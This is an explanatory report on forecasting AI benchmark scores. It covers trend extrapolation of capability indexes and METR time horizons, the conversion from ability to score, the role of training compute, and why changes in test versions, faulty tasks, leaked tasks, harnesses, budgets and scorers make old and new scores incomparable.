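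The test overstates how well forecasters could have done at the time. Each fit used only earlier data, but Epoch AI included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models among the candidates because it already knew that reasoning models had mattered. Nobody had a reason to fit separate lines in the summer of 2024. Several of the accelerating curves also performed well on individual measures, so the results don't establish how fast scores will grow next.

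Ho and colleagues used simulated scores to measure how quickly a forecaster could detect a change in the growth rate from scores alone. With a moderate amount of noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months if the doubling affected all models. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without any acceleration, so a forecaster who switched to a new rate at every alarm would often replace a good estimate with a bad one.

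Even after a real break in the trend, the new rate is very uncertain at first. From o1-mini to o1, the frontier gained 6.03 points in 96 days, or 22.9 a year. Extending that rate from o1 gives 157.3 for GPT-5, 7.3 points too high. Partial pooling applies here too. Averaging the old rate of 6 points a year with the new 22.9 gives 14.5, close to the rate that later emerged, although nobody could have known in advance that equal weights were right.

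The date of the 2024 break is also uncertain. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths to October. For the same task lengths, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend to February or March, and notes that several models without reasoning lie on it. OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September. The early dates may come from fitting a line that can bend but not jump, since such a line has to steepen before a sudden rise in scores to reach the higher scores after it.

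The difference between a jump and a steeper slope also matters for METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed. Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-off step at Anthropic's Mythos model with no change in the rate, but grants that someone could argue for this from the public models alone. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports. Infobae adds METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

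After a one-off step, the forecaster should start from the new, higher score and keep the old rate. After a change of slope, the rate has to change as well. If the old rate was 14 points a year and has doubled, the expected gain is 4.7 points instead of 2.3 over the next two months, and 28 instead of 14 over a year. The forecaster can't tell from one new release whether there has been a step or a change of slope.

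### How far back should the data go?

METR's task lengths show how much a projection depends on its starting date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a straight-line method can be applied to its logarithm, and the slope can be expressed as a doubling time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending it to the end of 2026 gives very different answers:

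| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 122 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, gives a similar figure, somewhat less than 20 hours, for the longest window. The choice of window changes the projection by a factor of more than five. Measurement error is also large but matters less. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

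A longer window gives a steadier estimate because it contains more data, but much of that data comes from before the break. A shorter window follows the recent pace but includes few models. When METR first suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, the estimate came from only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. METR did not re-estimate the horizons of models from before 2023, so it warns against comparing the old and new growth rates over the whole period.

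*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower pace, with a doubling time of about 6 months. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from which models succeeded at them, then converts difficulty into human working time. *BRIDGE* describes this result as independent confirmation of METR's trend, but the conversion relies on METR's human timings. The calculation also uses the best model in each two-month period, whether or not that model set a record.

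The ECI provides another check, because Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises nearly linearly with capability, by 3.69 for each of their units. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 corresponds to a doubling time of about 117 days, and the older rate of 6 points a year to about 272 days. Frontier progress since reasoning models appeared therefore supports a doubling time between METR's two shorter-window figures. Data from after the break are the better starting point for a forecast one or two generations ahead, with some weight on the slower long-run rate for longer forecasts.

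### Forecasting the next record

An alternative for the frontier is to forecast the size of each new record instead of a trend over time. Speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, has record lists long enough to develop such a model. In 25 speedrunning categories, improvements tended to shrink as records accumulated, roughly following a power law:

size of the nth improvement ≈ A × n^(−k)

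A random-effects model, another form of partial pooling, estimates separate values for each category while pulling them towards the average of all categories. On speedruns, it predicted new records better than a forecast of no improvement. It also beat a constant forecast on machine-learning benchmarks, but even the longest-running benchmark had only about a dozen improvements, too few to establish that improvements follow a power law. If they do, roughly one improvement in fifty is more than ten times as large as the recent ones.

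The gains between successive ECI records show little sign of shrinking. Of the 12 gains across the 13 record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, the first six averaged 2.3 points and the last six 2.0, and the whole difference comes from o1's gain of 6.03 at the start. It is not surprising that the gains have shrunk so little, because the ECI has no maximum, whereas a speedrun can't take less than zero time. The power law is a more natural fit for the error rate on a single benchmark, which also can't fall below zero.

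Forecasting the frontier on a given date also requires estimating how often new records occur. On average, the 12 gains were 2.15 points each and came 53 days apart. If neither figure changes, the frontier rises by 14.9 points a year, almost the same as the drift in the backtest.

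## What best predicts the score on one particular benchmark?

To predict a model's score on a single benchmark, a forecaster still has to convert its projected ECI into a percentage. The forecaster could also start from something other than general ability, such as the model's release date or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it).

A model's general ability, as measured by its results on other benchmarks, is the best predictor of its score on a particular one. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of older models and used them to predict the scores of newer ones. The root mean square error was 6.8 percentage points when they predicted from results on other benchmarks, 8.0 from users' ratings of the model's answers, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. Release date had the largest error, probably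 because developers release small, weak models in the same months as their strongest ones.

Nobody has measured the ability of a model that isn't out yet, but a forecaster can always choose a date. The two-step method therefore predicts ability from the date, then predicts the score from ability.

### The two-step method

The method joins two equations:

ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

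The straight line is the kind of trend used above to project the ECI. The sigmoid is the ECI equation in another notation, with e as the benchmark's slope and −f/e as its difficulty.

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best available score, so they fitted the line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the sigmoid to all models because they assumed that models of equal ability get the same score, whether or not they are frontier models.

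Putting the line into the sigmoid gives

score = σ(ec × date + ed + f)

The two-step method gives the same type of curve as a direct fit of the score to the date, σ(a × date + b), so it can only do better by estimating a and b more accurately. A direct fit to frontier scores has only a handful of points. The two-step method can also use weaker models' scores to help estimate how fast the score rises with ability, and data from models that never took this benchmark to help estimate how fast ability rises with time.

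ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, can serve as an example. In Epoch AI's published illustration it has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the frontier would reach 157 six months later. The logit of the expected score is then

0.21 × (157 − 145.4) = 2.44

which converts to 92%. At an ECI of 150 the expected score is 72%, so half a year of progress adds about 20 percentage points.

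The same seven-point difference in ECI can change the score by much more or much less than that. The table shows the expected change from several starting points and includes for comparison WeirdML, a coding benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08.

| ECI | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 122 to 129 | 0.7% to 3.1% | 13.3% to 21.2% |
| 136 to 143 | 12.2% to 37.7% | 32.0% to 45.2% |
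| 143 to 150 | 37.7% to 72.4% | 45.2% to 59.1% |
| 150 to 157 | 72.4% to 92.0% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| 164 to 171 | 98.0% to 99.5% | 81.6% to 88.6% |

Every row multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 4.3. When a model fails almost everything, its odds are so low that multiplying them by 4.3 yields only a few more successes. When it solves almost everything, few failures are left to remove. In calculus terms, one extra ECI point changes a score of p by about

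slope × p × (1 − p)

For ARC-AGI this is 5.3 percentage points at a score of 50%, 1.0 at 95% and 0.2 at 99%.

Real scores follow the pattern. In Epoch AI's older data set, GPT-4o is 6.9 ECI points above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and scores 6% on the competition problems of OTIS Mock AIME, compared with 1% for GPT-4. The medium setting of o1-mini is 6.3 points above GPT-4o and scores 45%. Near the top, GPT-5 is 5.4 points above o3 and scores 91%, compared with 84% for o3.

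An error in projected ability also has less effect on the forecast score when a benchmark is nearly solved. If the forecast ECI is three points too high, the forecast for ARC-AGI is about 15 percentage points too high for a model that actually scores 50%, but only about 2 points too high for one that scores 95%. A small error on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster judged the model's ability well.

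### Six routes to a frontier score

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues backtested the two-step method against direct forecasts. Each of the six routes they tested started from either release date or training compute and predicted the score directly, through Elo ratings, or through the first principal component.

The first principal component, or PC-1, summarizes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so PC-1 accounts for about 80% of the variance in the scores, according to earlier work that Pimpale and colleagues cite. They calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting, to keep the answer out of the input, and used only the scores of models released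 by the time of the forecast.

The website Chatbot Arena rates models with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Users compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer, and the site turns these votes into ratings. In the usual version of the formula, a model with a 400-point lead has 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison. A linear fit between the two measures accounts for 74% of the variance, so they overlap but are far from identical.

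PC-1 and Elo ratings both have practical drawbacks. PC-1 requires every model to have taken the same tests, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 100%. Elo ratings have no such ceiling, and nearly every well-known model has a rating. But they reflect what users like, and they depend on which other models are in the pool, so a forecast of a rating in two years' time only makes sense relative to today's models.

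The test covered the 38 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that also had Elo ratings. The leaderboard has six benchmarks:

- IFEval, on following precise instructions
- BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks
- MATH Lvl 5, the hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics
- GPQA, on graduate-level science
- MUSR, on reasoning in several steps from long stories
- MMLU-PRO, on professional and academic knowledge

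Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of nearly equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and tested it on the third, then fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. This is called an expanding window because the training data grow each time. They counted errors only for frontier models and skipped any test group without one. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points.

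| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method was to forecast PC-1 from the date and then the benchmark score from PC-1. Its error was about a third lower than that of forecasting the score directly from the date. Using Elo instead of PC-1 gave an error about a quarter lower than that of the direct forecast.

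The release date predicted scores much better here than in the comparison at the start of this section, where it came last. That comparison covered all the models, including weak ones released late, while this one covers only those at the frontier. The date is a fairly good guide to how good the best model is, but a poor one for an arbitrary new model.

Forecasting from compute through Elo worked worst, even though a straight line had fitted the relationship between compute and Elo closely. For frontier models, all four lines from date or compute to PC-1 or Elo accounted for more than 91% of the variance, so a close fit to a few past points doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A plausible reason for the poor forecasts is that the compute figures cover only pretraining, while the user votes behind Elo also depend on how the developer later trained the model to answer.

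The order of the six routes is uncertain because so few models reach the frontier. If the averages for the two best routes each rested on 20 errors, the whole difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could come from one forecast that missed by about 21 points on one route and was exactly right on the other. The errors also aren't independent, since the scores on all six benchmarks come from the same few models. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and add that some of their test windows lasted only two months, so the results give little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

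The backtest also lacks a last-value forecast, which would predict that the next frontier model will match the existing record. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from the method and how much from the short windows. Nearly all the models also predate reasoning models, so the test couldn't show how accurate any route is when models are trained in a new way.

PC-1 did best, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings in their forecasts for January 2026 because many frontier models lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. This was a reasonable choice because the difference in error was small. A forecaster today could instead use the ECI, which has no ceiling and doesn't require every model to be tested on the same benchmarks, though nobody appears to have evaluated it in the same backtest.

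### What does training compute add?

Forecasts of benchmark scores usually started from compute before release dates and ratings came into use. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (David Owen, Epoch AI, 2023) used models of 36 different sizes from 11 families, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude.

Raw compute can mislead, because developers often train a small model on more text than would be most efficient, in order to have a model that is cheap to run. Owen therefore began with a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting text:

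loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants from earlier training experiments, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The model's scaled compute is the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best choice of N and D. Pimpale and colleagues used the same correction.

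Owen then fitted curves to the scores of models with less scaled compute and predicted those of models with more. For a tenfold increase in scaled compute, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points for overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of tasks. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, because ability on a single task can appear suddenly as models grow. An overall score rises more smoothly because it averages many tasks that jump at different model sizes.

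These results don't separate compute from everything else that improved over the same years. Ho and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta families, where every model in a family used the same methods and data. On average, ten times the compute raised ability by 0.39 on their scale, or about 9 ECI points. At constant compute, better methods and data added 0.30 a year, or about 7 ECI points.

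Knowing a new model's compute could therefore improve a forecast considerably. A gain of nine ECI points would take a model from 50% to 87% on ARC-AGI. But the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in compute ranges from about 7 to 11 points across the three families, and the estimate for improved methods is even less precise, at roughly 2 to 12 points a year. Neither estimate is much use for reasoning models, because part of their gains comes from later stages of training.

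When Ho and colleagues instead fitted a line to models of all families and years, ten times the compute appeared to add about 12 ECI points. The figure is higher because newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so the line's slope includes some of the gains from methods. This overlap probably explains why compute and date gave nearly the same error in the direct forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, since each partly reflected the other.

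The largest test of compute as a predictor is the 2026 study of open models by Zhang and colleagues. The ceiling that they expected 98% of models to stay under is an S-shaped curve:

ceiling = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ compute)

Here y₀ is the lowest value of the ceiling, L is how far it can rise above that, and b can't be negative. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling is 83% on IFEval, 54% on MATH Lvl 5 and 42% on GPQA.

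The ceiling is the curve that minimizes a penalty called pinball loss. Each model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total penalty, and each model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total as long as more than 2% of the models lie above it, so the total is lowest when about 98% of them lie below.

The models fall into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested each period's curve on the next period's models. They grouped those models by compute and measured how far the share below the ceiling was from 98% in each group. This calibration error averaged 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that used the same ceiling at every level of compute.

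Calibration error is a limited basis for this comparison. If a forecaster set the ceiling at a score of 100%, all models would fall below it, only 2 points from the intended 98%. That forecaster would have a lower calibration error than the fitted curve. Pinball loss is a better test because it also penalizes a ceiling that is needlessly high. The curve's pinball loss on new models was 0.0049, about a fifth lower than the baseline's 0.0062, so compute helps moderately.

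The same caution applies to the stability of four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-PRO and MUSR). The intended share of new models below the old ceiling was 98%, and the actual share could be at most 2 points higher. A result within 2 points therefore means only that no more than about 4% of new models scored above the old ceiling, when 2% should have. That is still good evidence that the ceilings on these benchmarks barely moved from one period to the next.

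The ceiling on IFEval also rose, though less clearly than on MATH Lvl 5. In a separate analysis covering a longer period, Zhang and colleagues estimated ceilings from the number of parameters instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-PRO. A model's size or compute alone would have been almost useless for predicting a mathematics score several years ahead.

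Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to their scores. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute. Compute therefore seems to predict a model's general ability much better than it predicts whether the model will be unusually good at one kind of task.

Forecasters can't use training compute for most frontier models because there is no public estimate of it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines the public records of 62 selected AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open systems, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The sample is incomplete, but it includes many of the models that forecasters care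 about most. A curve fitted to the models with compute estimates would mostly describe open models and older closed ones.

### Strengths that one number misses

A model's general ability does not fully determine its score on a particular benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested their equation by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. This is easier than forecasting a new model's scores, because the fit included other scores from the same models.

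Pimpale and colleagues used PC-1 in a similar way and had a lower error of 6.8 points. This is probably because a single leaderboard ran all their tests under the same conditions, while Epoch AI's data come from many sources.

The shape of the curve doesn't seem to matter much. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and its mean squared error was 0.0095, slightly lower than the sigmoid's. The amount of data matters more. The equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40.

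A model's general ability helps predict its score on a particular benchmark because most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Some of the correlation comes from the spread of release dates. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark with a few scores spread over a long period will correlate highly with the others.

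Models of nearly equal ability can score very differently on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's older data set has six entries with an ECI between 136.2 and 136.5 and a score on OTIS Mock AIME. Those scores range from 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its plain setting to 51% for a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model.

Some of these differences vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, Ho and colleagues' equation predicted scores that were too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which tests models on identifying where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images.

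Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a similar conclusion using principal component analysis. A single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. The next most important dimension combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude models.

A forecaster can allow for such a pattern by using a developer's past residuals, the gaps between its models' actual and predicted scores. It is best to measure them in logits, because a gap of 5 percentage points means much more at 95% than at 50%. The average residual then needs shrinking towards zero, since a developer with only one or two results may just have been lucky:

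adjustment = n/(n + c) × average residual

This is the formula for the weight on a hitter's own record. In this case, n is the number of earlier models, and c is the variance of residuals within one developer's models divided by the variance of true average residuals across developers. If developers hardly differ, c is large and the adjustment is close to zero.

On OTIS Mock AIME, for example, the older data set has 40 entries from developers other than Anthropic with scores between 10% and 90%. A straight line fitted to the logits of these scores has a slope of 0.23 and puts the benchmark's difficulty at 137.0. Without a large allowance for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 all scored below this line, by an average of 0.80 logits.

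Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after these four. Its ECI in the plain setting was 138.07, for which the curve gives a logit of 0.24, or 56%. With an illustrative c of 1, the weight on the average residual is 4/5 and the adjustment is −0.64. The forecast becomes

0.24 − 0.64 = −0.40

or 40%. The actual score was 36%, so the adjustment reduces the miss from 20 points to 4. Using the full residual would have been almost exactly right, but a forecaster couldn't have known that after four models. The example is also a little too favourable, because Sonnet 4.5's ECI already reflects its score on this benchmark.

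The same adjustment would have made the forecast worse for Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget. Its ECI in that setting was 142.50, for which the curve gives 78%, exactly what it scored. Subtracting 0.64 logits would have lowered the forecast to 65%. The four earlier models, when allowed to reason at length, had been only 0.08 logits below the curve on average. On this benchmark, Anthropic's apparent weakness in mathematics is largely limited to one setting, so past residuals should come from the same setting as the score being forecast.

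When a single benchmark has too few scores for this, a wider group of benchmarks may be enough. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as the ECI. A model with an overall ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 160. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, this 5-point difference can raise the expected score from 50% to about 74%.

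### New benchmarks

The conversion from ability to score is least reliable when a benchmark is new and every model fails almost all of it. The forecaster then has to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope from scores that contain very little information about either.

Suppose that a model with an ECI of 150 scores 1% on a new benchmark. The logit of 1% is −4.6, so

slope × (150 − difficulty) = −4.6

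Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The benchmark could have a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 171.9, or a slope of 0.08 and a difficulty of 207.4. Both pairs fit the score perfectly, but they lead to very different forecasts if the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year.

| Slope | Difficulty | Score now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 171.9 | 1% | 16% | 78% |
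| 0.08 | 207.4 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

A second model's score gives only an uncertain estimate of the slope, because scores are inexact. Suppose that on a benchmark with 100 tasks, one model solves one task and a model five ECI points stronger solves two. The difference between the logits of their scores, divided by five, gives a slope of 0.14. If the stronger model had solved one task fewer, the slope would be zero, and if it had solved one more, it would be 0.22, so a single lucky answer can determine whether the forecast is for rapid progress or none.

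Early scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were too close to zero to predict how fast later models would improve. Epoch AI's older data set has ten entries for models released before o1 in December 2024. Their ECI values span more than nine points, yet all ten scored between 0% and 2%. The o1-mini model scored 2% in its medium setting and 1% in its high setting, which has the higher ECI. Then o1 scored 9%, and GPT-5 reached 27% eight months later.

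Owen reached the same conclusion using compute. When scores rise steeply, results from weak models alone don't reliably predict scores far ahead, so forecasters need a benchmark on which models have already made some progress. Ho and colleagues add that their equation probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve. If they are right, forecasts that use the estimated difficulty without correcting it will tend to be too low.

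When a benchmark has few informative scores, the best substitute for the missing information is the behaviour of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's current method assumes that all slopes come from one common distribution and estimates how widely they vary. This pulls the estimated slope of a benchmark with few informative scores towards a typical value and rules out extreme slopes. The typical value is only a starting point, because even the slopes of established benchmarks such as ARC-AGI and WeirdML can differ by a factor of more than two and a half.

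## When are an old score and a new score not comparable?

Every projection from earlier scores relies on the test staying the same. Organisations often change their tests, and a change in the test can look like a change in the models. Costa describes a score as the result of a model's ability, the benchmark version, the instructions and software testers give the model, its computing budget per task, the scorer and the date, plus random error. The difference between two models' scores measures progress only if the testing conditions match.

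Suppose a new version of a test moves every model's score by d points and a forecaster doesn't notice. The last-value forecast for the first model on the new version is off by an extra d points. The next forecast is unaffected because it starts from a score on the new version. Marcel's 5/4/3 blend is off by an extra d points for the first model, 7d/12 for the second and 3d/12 for the third, as the old scores drop out. A drift calculated from two scores T years apart, one from each version, is wrong by d/T points a year until the forecaster recalculates it. For example, if models gain 14 points a year and the new version lowers all scores by 13, two scores taken a year apart, one from each version, show a gain of only 1 point.

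### New versions

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of results on separate tests. Artificial Analysis lists nine versions of it for 2026, including four introduced in September. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as scoring it 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, on which Astra scored 53 and Sol 47. Its later page *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra 57, apparently on version 5.

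Sol's 61 and Astra's 53 come from different versions of the benchmark, so the 8-point difference between them doesn't show a decline between generations. When compared on the same version, Astra was level with Sol on version 4.1.1, 4 points ahead on version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and 6 points ahead on version 4.3.

Scores fell mainly because Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in place of ones the best models had nearly solved. Version 4.3 replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that models carry out through a computer's command line, with Terminal-Bench 4.0. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8% on the old set. Sol scored 39.9% on the new one. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so if Artificial Analysis had also measured Sol at close to 88.8% on the old set, this replacement alone would lower its index score by about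 4.9 points.

The harder tasks also made a larger lead possible for Astra. Sol scored 88.8% on the easier tasks, so Astra could have led by at most 11.2 percentage points there, which would have added 1.1 points to its lead on the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led by 19.2 percentage points, which added 1.9. The index had a similar reset in January, when the best models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

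### Faulty tasks

Correcting errors in a benchmark usually raises scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together were 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

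Faulty problems lower the highest score a model can get on a test, so Epoch AI rescales the old scores for the ECI. It assumes that 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, were faulty. That would make 57% the highest possible score, so Epoch AI divides the old scores by 0.57, which raises GPT-5's score from 27% to 47%. Without this step, a forecaster comparing old and new results could see a gain of 20 percentage points in a model that hadn't changed.

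| Old score | Rescaled score | Rise in percentage points | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 3.8 | 0.60 |
| 27% | 47.4% | 20.4 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 87.7% | 37.7 | 1.97 |

Adding the same number of points to every old score therefore doesn't work, and neither does adding a constant to the logits. The division is also an approximation, because it assumes that models never got credit for faulty problems and would have solved the corrected ones as often as the rest.

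An undetected ceiling also makes projections too high. If a forecaster starts from 27% and expects the odds to triple twice, the forecast is 77%, well above the 57% that a perfect model could have scored.

### Leaked and familiar tasks

If test problems or very similar ones get into the training data, newer models can score higher without being better at anything else. This is harder to detect than a new version of the test, because the test keeps its name and only the models trained after the leak benefit, so their higher scores look just like progress.

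Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, may be a case of the milder kind. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times Sol's previous record of 7.8%. But on Witness, a separate set of private puzzles, it was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Kaliaperumal considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles. If so, the score is still a fair starting point for forecasting ARC-AGI-3, but it exaggerates the gain in general ability.

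Private tests reduce the risk. Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that rests on private questions or answers from 20% to 40% in version 4.2 and to 45% in version 4.3. But a developer can still have access to a private test. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Harnesses and budgets

Even when the tasks stay the same, scores can change a lot with the harness, the software through which a model receives a task and acts on it. Willison reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the default harness and 99.9% with one that OpenAI designed, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with OpenAI's harness was also cheaper, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

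Both scores are real results, but they come from different combinations of model and software. Astra scores 55 percentage points above Sol's 7.8% with the default harness and 92 points above it with OpenAI's. In logits the gains are 3.0 and 9.4, so switching to OpenAI's harness adds 6.4, about twice the gain measured with the default harness. Logits exaggerate differences this close to 100%, but a forecaster who used Astra's 99.9% would still need to know what Sol could score with the same software.

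Changing the harness can also have a small and nearly equal effect on both models' scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40% with the harness that Artificial Analysis uses for its Intelligence Index. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they scored 56% and 37%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra's gain over Sol is 19 points with either harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses would make it 16 or 22.

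A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write while it works on a task. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI makes a model submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens and ends the attempt at 1,000,000. If a tester raises such a limit between model generations, the newer model may score higher only because it has more room to work. Artificial Analysis loosened its limits in June 2026, when it replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1. The old test allowed 100 rounds of action and a million input tokens per attempt, while the new one allowed 250 rounds and had no token limit.

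Two scores may also not be comparable if the model had a different number of attempts at each problem. Kaliaperumal gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 school mathematics problems. It solved 58 with a single answer to each and 62 when graded on the most common of four answers, a difference that could easily be luck. But at least one of the four answers was right on 79 problems, so a developer that counted any correct attempt could report a score 21 points higher than the single-answer score for the same model.

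### Scorers and sources

Another AI model often marks the answers to a benchmark. In August, Artificial Analysis switched three of its tests to a newer marking model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated a fourth test. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A forecaster could mistake a gain of that size for the improvement from a new generation of models.

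Computer-scored tests can also change in ways that make old and new scores incomparable. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, used to fail any program that ran for more than 60 seconds. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds because some correct programs needed more time.

Developers and independent testers may also differ in several of these conditions at once. Kaliaperumal fitted a trend to 14 scores from both kinds of source on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software bugs, and found that the odds of success grew by a factor of 5.8 a year. OpenAI reported the 85.1% for GPT-5.5, while an independent tester reported the 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released 11 weeks later. At that rate of growth, a score of 85.1% would rise to only about 89% in 11 weeks. The other 7 points could reflect an unusually good model or the change of tester. Separating the two would require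 a score for GPT-5.5 from the same independent tester.

### Linking two versions

Models that have taken both versions of a test can show how the old scale relates to the new one. The usual link is a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score)

Here g is the chosen scale, such as the logit, the logarithm or the plain score. If β is 1, the two versions differ only by the constant α on that scale. If β is greater than 1, the new version spreads the models further apart, so converting an old score on that scale means multiplying it by β as well as adding α.

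Three models other than Astra have published scores on versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

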